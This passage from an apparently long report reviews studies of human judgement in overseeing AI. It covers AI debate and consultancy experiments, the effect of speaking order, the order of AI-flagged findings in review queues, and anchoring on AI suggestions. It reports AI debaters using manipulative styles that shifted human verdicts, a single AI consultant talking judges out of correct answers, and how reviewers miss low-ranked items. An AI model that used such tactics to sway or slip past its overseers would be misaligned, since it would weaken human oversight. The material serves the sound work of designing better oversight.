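After exclusions, 369 people each judged one debate and earned a $0.50 bonus if they named the culprit. The manipulative styles shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 66.9% of verdicts when it used a manipulative style and 49.7% when its opponent did, and the 8.6-point shift is half the difference between these two rates.

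The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for wordiness, and none was statistically significant on its own. Only 72 to 76 people judged each style, too few to show which is the most dangerous, or even that each one works.

Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues tried each manipulated debate on six language models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and a style picked at random might have less effect. A debater trained to win could also find something that works better.

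In the plain debates, the first speaker won 70.8% of the 72 verdicts, slightly more than when it used a manipulative style. The second speaker won 29.2% of verdicts in plain debates and 50.3% when it used a manipulative style, so all of the visible effect came from the second speaker. This may be chance, given how few people judged the plain debates, but it could also mean that the styles mostly helped whichever side was losing.

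### Did speaking first help?

Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the order formula from the previous section, these figures correspond to a content term of about 0.08 and an order term of about 0.45. Taken at face value, speaking first influenced the verdict more than five times as much as being right. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%, and the order term was about 0.9. The largest estimate of the order term in the previous section for human comparisons of written answers was 0.13.

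However, each story had a fixed speaking order. The culprit's side always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and always second in those about a briefcase and a school trophy. The 63% comes entirely from the first pair of stories and the 41% from the second. If the truth was easier to argue in the first pair, the same percentages could arise with no order effect. Liu and colleagues balanced speaking order against which side was right and which side used a manipulative style, but to balance it against the story they would have had to run each story in both orders.

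The reported p-value for the order effect (p < 0.001) was calculated as if the 369 verdicts were separate pieces of evidence about order, but order varied only between four stories. If order made no difference and some stories were easier than others, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the culprit's side spoke first in the two easiest, because there are six ways to choose two stories from four. The two stories where the culprit's side spoke first did have the highest accuracy, at 72% and 66% among judges who explained their verdicts, compared with 51% and 29% in the other two. Even this pattern, the clearest that four stories can produce, is weak evidence that order matters.

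Some evidence suggests that the briefcase and trophy stories were not simply harder. Readers vote on each suspect on the website that published the mysteries, and by those votes each speaking order had one clear-cut story and one closer one. In the trophy story, 1,161 readers called the culprit guilty and 156 called him innocent, yet about half the judges who explained their verdicts got it wrong. The six language models that Liu and colleagues used for screening also did no worse on these two stories, naming the culprit in 8 of 12 verdicts on the plain debates, against 5 of 12 for the other pair. But the website's readers had the whole story, while the judges had only what the debaters told them, and speaking order may have affected the language models too.

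An order effect is plausible, but 0.45 is not a reliable estimate of its size. The manipulation result doesn't have this weakness, because every story appeared with the manipulative style on either side.

If the order effect is real, it probably comes from the order in which judges read the speeches. Each side had instructions to make its accusation independently and to rebut a fixed summary of the opposing case, so the second speaker could not exploit the first one's wording. Judges had to read every speech in sequence before giving a verdict, which fits the belief-adjustment account of judgments made once, at the end. But the side that spoke first never spoke last, so the figures combine any advantage of going first with any advantage of going last.

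### Balanced order and real corrections

Carro and colleagues wrote a true and a false statement on each of 100 subjects. One subject was American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the technology was not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements in speeches of up to 100 words. Each debate had two versions, with the order of the speeches in each round reversed in the second.

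The study had 507 human judges across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, 92 people answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another 80 people took part in consultancy, in which a single AI argued for one of the two statements and answered the judge's questions. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

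Random guessing is unlikely to explain the debate group's improvement, although the group started at only 41% on a two-choice question and would have moved towards 50% if everyone had just guessed again. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, but only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. Under consultancy, people switched in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one, with 16 of 39 going from wrong to right and 18 of 41 from right to wrong.

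The final scores are less decisive, since a nine-point gap between groups of 92 and 80 people could easily be chance. Confidence rose in both groups, but it rose more with consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than with debate (from 58 to 68).

Swapping the speeches doesn't show whether individual judges depended on order. Carro and colleagues report accuracy by order only for language models acting as judges. People averaged 57.6%, and they may have done equally well with both versions. With an order term of 0.45, they may instead have scored 68% when the true side came first and 47% when it came second. The data are public, so a new analysis may be enough to find out, provided the files record which version each person read.

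The average result for language models conceals large differences between them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right 83.3% of the time when the true argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B, another small model, was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect. The debaters wrote simultaneously, but reading order still affected the smaller models. In earlier work on sequential debates, some of the same researchers had found the opposite bias, towards the second speaker.

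### Judges who already have an opinion

People often come to a debate with a view, unlike the judge in the belief-adjustment example, who started at 0.5. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. These judges assessed factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and could question the AI systems between rounds. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time.

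| Judges' prior beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised the scores of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues also report a benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges, but that is the difference between their final scores after debate and after consultancy. About half of it is due to consultancy lowering those judges' scores. For sceptical judges, the same difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

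A consultant arguing alone strongly influenced judges who disagreed with it. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of all their consultancies but in only 8.6% of their debates. Having an opponent who can object seems to protect people from being talked out of a correct belief.

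Debate was less likely to correct judges who were confident in a wrong answer. Among judges who started with a wrong answer, 61.5% of those with low confidence switched to the right one, compared with 50.0% at moderate confidence and 33.3% at high confidence. Carro and colleagues also found somewhat larger gains among people who started out less sure, though the difference was not significant.

Judges in both studies gave an answer before the debate, which is necessary to measure how their minds change. Answering first could also make them stick to that answer. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step, so the size of any such effect is unknown. A team that mainly needs verdicts could ask only a small random sample of judges for a first answer.

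The effect of judges' prior beliefs can also be mistaken for an order effect. If the side that most people already agree with always speaks first, it will often win even if the order has no effect. Choosing at random which side speaks first on each question avoids this.

### Which remedies work on people?

The most direct remedy for the effect of reading order is to make two versions of a debate, with the speeches in opposite orders, and show each to half the judges. This takes little extra work if the debaters write simultaneously, because the same speeches serve for both versions. Carro and colleagues used swapping with human judges, but none of these three studies compared swapped transcripts with a fixed order, so its benefit for people is inferred from the fact that each debater is read first equally often.

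If the figures of 63% and 41% did reflect order, an even split between the two orders would make 52% of verdicts right, whichever side the designer labelled A. This is fair, but a majority vote would need roughly 1,000 independent judges to have a 90% chance of finding the culprit.

Adding judges who all read the debate in the same order can make the verdict less accurate. If each of three judges is right 41% of the time with one order, their majority is right only 37% of the time. If each is right 63% of the time with the other order, the majority is right 69% of the time. The gap between the two orders grows from 22 points to 32. A panel should therefore include judges who read each order, in equal numbers if possible.

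In a sequential debate, the second speaker can tailor each reply to what the first has just said and can end with a claim that nobody answers. Simultaneous turns give both sides the same information, but they slow rebuttals and leave both closing speeches unanswered. People have successfully judged simultaneous debates in studies, but those studies did not use human judges to compare them with sequential debates.

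A designer could also change who opens each round. Carro and colleagues did this when panels of language models discussed their verdicts, reversing the speaking order in the second round so that every participant had the same average position. With two debaters, the order becomes A, B, B, A. But A then speaks both first and last, which would be an advantage if judges gave extra weight to those positions. The designer would therefore still need to run the reversed version, B, A, A, B, as well.

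**Evidence checklists.** Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, much as others have proposed for courtroom judges. They did not test this, but they found that judges who cited physical evidence as the reason for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the useful clues differed from story to story. In the necklace case, heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief, and 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback case, judges who relied on physical evidence were slightly less accurate (12 of 19 were right, compared with 31 of the other 41). Judges who used it also sided with the manipulative debater 69% of the time. A checklist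 that favours one kind of clue could therefore mislead people. Having them review each side's main evidence seems more promising, and might weaken order effects by making them reread the early speeches, but this needs a trial.

Warning judges about manipulation may not improve accuracy either. Judges who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it less often than other judges (48% vs. 63%), but they named the right culprit about as often (52% vs. 51%). The manipulative side was telling the truth in half the debates, so distrusting it also meant rejecting good arguments.

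**Combining votes.** Carro and colleagues tested combining human verdicts after the fact, by forming 72 groups of three from people who had judged the same debate separately. After the debate, a simple majority was right in 62.5% of groups and a vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right in 65.3%, a difference of two groups. Individual judges in the experiments that supplied these votes were right 58.6% of the time. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 62.8% of the time, so the simple vote did about as well as expected, and any extra benefit from weighting remains unproven.

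Weighting judges' votes by confidence helps only if confident judges are more often right. In Carro and colleagues' pooled debate and discussion data, people who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. But in the detective debates, judges who chose one of the top two confidence ratings on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time, and confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the manipulative side. Counting votes equally is safer when a debater may be using manipulative tactics.

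Letting judges talk to each other before they decide doesn't seem to help. Carro and colleagues had 127 people discuss a debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A team that wants its judges to discuss a case should record their votes beforehand.

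## Ordering a queue or a ranked list

A debate judge normally reads every speech, but a reviewer with a long list may not reach the end, so the order affects whether they look at an item at all, as well as how they judge it. An AI system that scans software for security holes can produce more warnings than a team has time to read, and a serious one near the bottom may go unread. People who review changed files, search results or flagged posts have the same problem.

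### The examination model

To catch a defect, a reviewer has to examine the item and recognise what is wrong with it. For an item at rank k, counting from the top of the list,

P(defect caught at rank k) = P(reviewer examines rank k) × P(reviewer recognises the defect when examining it).

The first factor is the examination rate, e_k, and the second is the recognition rate, r. Research on web search applies the same idea to clicks instead of catches, and *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) calls it the position-based model.

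In this invented example, an AI tool lists ten warnings. The reviewer always examines the first, examines each later one 10 percentage points less often than the one above it, and recognises 80% of the defects they examine.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of examination | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
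| Chance of catching a defect | 80% | 72% | 64% | 56% | 48% | 40% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% |

The reviewer examines 5.5 warnings on average and has a 44% chance of catching a defect at a random rank. Training reviewers to recognise every defect they examine would raise the chance of catching one at the bottom of the list only from 8% to 10%. Moving the same warning to the top instead would raise it to 80%.

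The model assumes that r is the same at every rank. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but there is some evidence that r varies with rank.

### Attention and trust in search results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of students who used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first two results about equally often and at later ones less often. Attention fell sharply after the fifth or sixth result, where the visible part of the page ended. Below that point, rank affected attention much less. In a review tool, the bottom edge of the screen could therefore affect what reviewers look at as much as rank does.

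The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. The first result might have been the better one, so the researchers ran another experiment in which they secretly reordered Google's results for some participants. Of the 16 participants with usable recordings, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. Other people judged how relevant each result was.

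In the swapped condition, when participants clicked only one of the top two results, they chose the upper one 15 times out of 16 if it was more relevant and 10 times out of 17 if it was less relevant. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because people seem to rely on the search engine's judgement as well as their own. The counts come from only five people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But if reviewers behave the same way, they may take a warning less seriously because the tool put it lower, even when they read it.

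### Search rankings and opinions

Larger experiments have tested whether the order of search results can change what people think. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known ones in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) included in testimony to the US Senate. In one experiment, 2,100 Americans read about two Australian politicians, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and said whom they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine and answered again. Everyone had access to the same web pages, but one group saw those favouring Gillard first, another saw those favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate.

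Epstein and Robertson report that votes for the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that this measure adds together the shifts towards both candidates, although anyone manipulating an election would favour only one. Across the two biased groups of 700 people each, votes for the favoured candidate rose from 701 to 961, which is a 37% increase in votes but an increase of only 19 percentage points in vote share.

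Comparing the final votes with the control group's is more informative. Gillard got 54% of the vote in the control group, where the pages alternated, 70% when her pages came first and 33% when Abbott's did. Order moved her share by 16 to 21 points. That is a large effect, but the participants knew almost nothing about the candidates.

The effect was much smaller in an experiment with 2,150 voters during India's 2014 election, most of whom knew the candidates well. The reported increase was 10.6%, and Zweig calculates that the rankings shifted between 2% and 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate. Press reports often quoted shifts of 20% or 80%. According to Zweig, the 20% figure leaves out people who moved away from the favoured candidate, and the 80% figure comes from one of many demographic subgroups, some of which will show extreme results by chance.

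Epstein and various colleagues have since replicated the effect. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) found a 39.0% increase with British politicians. A banner warning that the ranking was biased reduced this to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result showing which candidate it favoured reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results removed the effect. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) found increases of 17.8% to 30.9% on three topics unrelated to elections. For opinions about AI, the increase was 25.0%, which was 31 more people out of 246, or 13 percentage points.

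These results have at least two possible explanations. People may give more weight to a page because it ranks higher, or they may read only the top pages and adopt the view that most of them express. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They gave 364 people with mild opinions ten search results on a topic such as whether zoos should exist, with five results for each side. Some people saw the sides mixed, while others saw all five results for one side first. Opinions changed by about the same amount in each group, which suggests that order matters mainly because it determines what people read.

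Draws and colleagues compared the groups only on how far opinions moved, not in which direction, which is a weakness. If one-sided lists pushed people towards the view at the top, and mixed lists pushed them equally far in either direction, the averages would look the same. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) gives some independent support for the reading explanation, because biased rankings predicted changes of opinion only when people clicked through to the articles.

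A manager who reads the first page of an AI's findings to decide whether a product is safe may be in a similar position to these searchers. If the tool puts its most alarming findings first, the manager will get too bleak a picture of the whole list. Showing the number of findings of each kind above the list would help.

### File order in code review

Code review is closer to checking AI output, and the evidence includes an experiment with known defects. Developers submit changes as a pull request, which other developers check before the changes become part of the software. Popular tools such as GitHub list the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests. After accounting for the number of changed lines and whether a file was a test, they found that files further down the list received fewer comments.

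They then asked 106 developers to review five short files without telling them that two contained planted bugs. One bug was a missing check for a special case, and the other was a missing "break" command. For 56 developers, the special-case bug was in the first file and the missing break was in the last. The other 50 saw these two files swapped.

| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
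|---|---|---|
| Special case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the special-case bug was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues report 64% lower odds of detection, which means the share of developers who found the bug fell by about two-fifths.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of position on whether developers found the missing break. Every developer had one bug in the first file and one in the last, so we can also compare the two positions within each person. Fifty developers found exactly one bug, and 34 of them found the one in the first file. If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

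The first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Six minutes is long enough to read about 45 lines, so some of the developers who missed the last bug had probably looked at the code. Developers may therefore have been less likely to recognize a bug in the last file, as well as less likely to examine the code. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention declines over a series of items, or that reviewers' working memory is strained by the end.

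Reviewers may not notice that position affects them. About three-quarters of the participants said that position had not affected whether they found each bug. Yet in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a survey of 1,355 developers, 63.9% were concerned that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs. Developers may accept that order matters in general without believing that it affected a review they have just finished.

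The effect of file order on the quality of finished software is less clear. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change that file fixed a bug in it. The rate rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. This association is very small, and position may not be the cause. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and alphabetical order tends to put certain kinds of files last. The measure is also crude, since it implies that reviewers missed a bug in more than half of the files.

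Reviewers can also read items in a different order from the one displayed. Rahman, Codabux and Roy report that *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) found that 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often starting with the largest changes or with tests. This would weaken any effect of position in real projects.

Direct evidence on ranked lists of AI findings is scarce. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that developers changed their code after 60% of valid comments from people, but after only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI tools, depending on the tool. Comments on specific pieces of code led to changes more often than comments on the whole pull request. The study didn't test the order of comments, but with response rates this low, a designer shouldn't assume that developers will read an AI's list to the end.

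### Order across a session

Order can matter even if a reviewer examines every item, because earlier items may affect later verdicts. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that annotators judged items differently depending on their order. Several processes could cause this, and each would leave a different pattern in the data.

When a moderator labels posts as harmful or harmless, each verdict may depend on the item immediately before it. A rude post may seem mild straight after a death threat, or the moderator may just repeat the previous label. Both effects can occur at any point in the session.

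Fatigue would instead make mistakes more common towards the end of the queue, much as people can become less vigilant over a series of approvals. A tired moderator would miss more harmful posts and might also flag more harmless ones.

The moderator's standards can change too. After a hundred vicious posts, the moderator may label only the worst ones "harmful". The share of posts with that label would then fall steadily, even if the moderator could still tell which of two posts was worse.

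A team can look for these patterns by giving each reviewer a different random order, recording it, and showing a few items both early and late. If everyone works through the same order, adding reviewers doesn't cancel out the effect of order, because the same items always come last. In the exam exercise that Faas and colleagues used, for example, marking 41 answers in a fixed order could disadvantage the same students every time.

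Regular breaks might reduce reviewers' fatigue, and showing them the same reference examples throughout the session might keep their standards steady. Sorting by risk could make those standards less steady, because reviewers see the most extreme items first and later ones may seem mild by comparison.

### Estimating examination rates

Counting catches at each rank doesn't reveal how often reviewers examine it, because a good ranking puts more defects near the top. Randomly swapping neighbouring items solves this. Suppose the tool exchanges the items at ranks 4 and 5 in a random half of all lists. Each item is then equally likely to appear in either place, so on average

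catches at rank 5 ÷ catches at rank 4 = e_5 ÷ e_4.

The number of defects and the recognition rate cancel out, so the team doesn't need to know how many defects reviewers missed. With the invented rates, the ratio is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The team can repeat this for every pair of neighbouring ranks and multiply the ratios to get each rank's examination rate relative to the first. For example, e_3/e_1 = (e_2/e_1) × (e_3/e_2).

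The swaps can't show whether reviewers sometimes skip even the first item. If trust bias makes reviewers less likely to recognise a defect lower down, the ratios will include that effect as well as the drop in examination. This is acceptable for correcting the number of catches, but not for measuring attention alone.

Neighbour swaps do little harm because they move an item by only one place, but errors build up when a team multiplies many ratios. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) instead swaps items from various ranks with the top item, which compares each rank directly with the first. These swaps are fine for most web searches, but one could send an urgent security warning to the bottom of the list.

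### Correcting feedback with inverse weights

Teams can train the next version of a ranking on the defects reviewers catch. If the old version ranked a type of defect low and reviewers seldom looked that far down, they will have caught few examples of it. Unless the training corrects for this, the new version may treat that type as rare and rank it low again, and reviewers would keep missing it.

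Inverse weighting corrects for this by counting each catch at rank k as 1/e_k catches. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) describes its use with clicks in web search. Suppose that, across many lists like the ten-item example, 50 real defects of one type appear at rank 2 and 50 of another type appear at rank 9. Reviewers would catch about 36 of the first type and 8 of the second. Dividing by the examination rates gives 36/0.9 = 40 and 8/0.2 = 40, correctly showing that the two types are equally common. Both estimates are below 50 because the weights don't correct for defects that reviewers examined but failed to recognise.

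The estimate for rank 9 is much less reliable, because one extra catch there adds 5 to the total, compared with 1.1 at rank 2. For each defect, the weighted count has a variance of

r/e_k − r²,

which grows quickly as e_k approaches zero. With 50 defects, the standard deviation is about 3.5 at rank 2 and 13 at rank 9. A mistake in the examination rate also does more damage there. If the team thinks reviewers examine rank 9 only 10% of the time, its estimate doubles from 40 to 80.

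Capping the weights reduces this noise but still leaves the team underestimating defects near the bottom. If reviewers never examine a rank, weighting cannot correct for the defects they missed there.

Another approach compares only items that people probably saw, so it doesn't need examination rates. If a person clicks the third search result but not the second, they probably saw the second and found it less promising. Joachims and colleagues found that preferences inferred this way matched a human judge's 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who opens one warning probably saw the unopened warnings above it and found them less promising. They may not have seen the unopened warnings at the bottom of the list, so those are weak evidence of what the reviewer thought.

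### Comparing ways to share out attention

Suppose a team has 100 ten-item lists, each with one real defect, and the same invented examination and recognition rates as before. The AI spots 80 of the defects and spreads them evenly across the top three places. It misjudges the other 20 and spreads them evenly across the bottom three.

| Design | Examinations per list | Catches among the 80 well-ranked defects | Catches among the 20 misranked defects | Total |
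|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk order, one reviewer | 5.5 | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Random order, one reviewer | 5.5 | 35 | 9 | 44 |
| Risk order, plus a compulsory check of one random item from the bottom three | 6.3 | 58 | 7 | 65 |
| Two reviewers, with alternate items from the risk order | 8 | 62 | 10 | 72 |
| Two reviewers, both reading the full list in risk order | 11 | 73 | 6 | 79 |
| Two reviewers, one reading from the top and one from the bottom | 11 | 62 | 15 | 77 |

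These figures assume that two reviewers catch defects independently, and that a reviewer given five items examines them as often as they would examine the first five on a longer list.

A single reviewer catches more defects in total in risk order than in random order because most defects are near the top. With these rates, this holds as long as the AI ranks more than half of the defects well. But the defects that the AI misranks may be the most serious. If each of the 20 misranked defects did more than four times as much harm as each of the others, reviewing in random order would prevent more harm.

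Alphabetical order has neither advantage. It doesn't put risky files first, and unlike random order it keeps putting the same files last.

Splitting the list between two reviewers helps because each has fewer items to check. It works less well if the items depend on one another, as files in a code change often do, because neither reviewer sees the whole change. Two reviewers can avoid this problem by each reading the full list, starting from opposite ends. They catch nearly as many defects as two reviewers who both start at the top, and more than twice as many of the misranked ones.

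Random checks of the bottom items add only a few catches, but they show whether the ranking is working. Because the team sets the chance of selection, it doesn't have to estimate an examination rate. In the example, each bottom item has a one-in-three chance of a compulsory check, so the team can estimate the number of recognisable defects among the bottom items by multiplying the catches from these checks by three.

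Reviewers may not correct a bad ranking on their own. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order of Google's results, the average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. It would have moved to about 8.3 if participants had kept choosing the same results. Participants looked further down the reversed list, but none suspected that anyone had altered it.

If an AI ranks its own answers for review with the least confident first, its confident errors will come last. Reviewers can estimate how common these errors are by checking a random sample from the bottom of the list. If they check 300 answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the answers in that part of the list contain errors they would recognise.

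## Deciding when the reviewer sees the AI's suggestion

A tool may show the AI's answer as soon as a reviewer opens an item, as the exam exercise did with the AI's points. It could instead hide those points until the marker chooses a score, or show them only on request.

| Sequence | What a marker does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion first | Sees the AI's 7 points beside the answer, then enters a score | The 7 pulls the score towards it |
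| Own judgement first | Enters a score, sees the 7, and may then change the score | The marker sticks to a wrong first score |
| Suggestion on request | Clicks a button to see the 7, before or after forming a view | The marker clicks straight away every time |
| Suggestion filled in | Finds a 7 in the score field and accepts or replaces it | Accepting takes less work than correcting |

### Weight of advice

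Researchers often measure the pull of a suggestion by its weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

The marker in the earlier anchoring example moves from 4 points to 6 after seeing the AI's 7, which is two-thirds of the way to the AI's score, so the weight is (6 − 4)/(7 − 4) = 0.67. A marker who ignores the AI has a weight of 0, and one who adopts its score has a weight of 1. Moving away from the AI's score gives a negative weight, and overshooting it gives a weight above 1. If the marker and the AI agree from the start, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

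A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If w is the weight, the error in the final score is

(1 − w) × marker's error + w × AI's error.

If the marker's and the AI's errors are unrelated and neither marks too high or too low on average, the best weight to give the AI's mark is s_M²/(s_M² + s_AI²), where s_M and s_AI are the standard deviations of the marker's and the AI's errors. This weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate, and 0.8 if the standard deviation is 2 points for the marker's errors and 1 point for the AI's.

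In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how far an AI's predictions shifted the estimates of 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with the AI's prediction on the screen. On average, they moved 51% of the way from their first estimate towards the AI's. The figure was 48% when they could take their time and 54% when they had a ten-second countdown (p = 0.017). In earlier research the paper cites, people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards advice.

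The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But experts also made some mistakes by following the AI. One DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, and in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of that threshold was on the wrong side with the AI. In 29 estimates, the AI led an expert to the correct side. The harmful switches were no more common when there was a countdown, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth than without one.

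The 0.51 is probably too high as a measure of the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the formula that always gives a result between 0 and 1, because it ignores the direction of a change. Suppose an expert estimates 40% the first time and 30% two weeks later, and the AI's estimate is 60%. The ordinary formula gives −0.5, but the adjusted version gives 0.25, even if the expert ignored the AI. Hurried estimates probably also vary more, which could explain part of the increase under time pressure. A control group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how much of the 0.51 came from ordinary inconsistency.

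### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think about a problem before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested different ways of timing an AI's suggestions. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it.

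| Correct choice of ingredient | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the table implies that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people more sceptical of good suggestions as well as bad ones. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay.

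*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared showing radiologists the AI's assessment from the start with showing it after they had made a provisional diagnosis. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its assessment from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a diagnosis first.

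On the findings with the clearest right answers, seeing the AI's suggestion first, rather than judging first, raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. These differences are small and come from very few people, but they fit the pattern in the meal experiment. Radiologists who judge first follow the AI less, whether it is right or wrong.

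Forcing functions can make a reviewer wait or type an answer without ensuring that the reviewer thinks, and later evidence on them is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy demanding thought, and Buçinca and colleagues had also found larger benefits among people who do.

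### Sticking to a first answer

The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses after seeing the AI's assessment. Most of their diagnoses already matched it, but they revised only about 5% of those that didn't. The AI was more accurate overall, so they probably kept many errors that it could have corrected. Fogliato and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including the effort of reopening a finished case and a tendency to look for evidence that supports one's first view.

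In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed the same reluctance with visual logic puzzles. The 27 participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. They then read or saw an explanation of that answer, which left their accuracy at 48.8% but made them more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI had been about 76% accurate in the past, so they would probably have scored much better by copying it. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting one from the AI.

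*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements of news headlines. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong. People therefore usually kept their first answer either way, which protects them when the AI is wrong but loses much of the benefit when it is right.

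Judging first can also discourage people from asking for help. Fogliato and colleagues let the radiologists say when they would want a colleague's opinion. Among radiologists who disagreed with the AI, those who had made a diagnosis before seeing its assessment asked for a second opinion less often than those who had seen the assessment from the start.

The radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image on average in both sequences, although answering first should take longer because the reviewer has to consider each item twice. Individual times varied so much, however, that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The extra step might also matter more in fast work, such as marking an exam answer in 15 seconds.

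A team can get some protection just by having reviewers read the source material before the AI's output, without asking for a verdict in between. In a shopping experiment reported in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people read a product description, an AI summary of customer reviews, and some of the reviews themselves. The AI summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews than when they read it afterwards, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants rated the product after every step, so their earlier ratings may have contributed to the effect. The result is a reason to show someone checking an AI's summary of a long log at least the key entries first.

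### Asking for advice and losing "I don't know"

A button that reveals the suggestion on request lets a confident reviewer ignore the AI and an unsure one get help. Sometimes, though, an unsure reviewer should leave the question open or pass it to somebody else.

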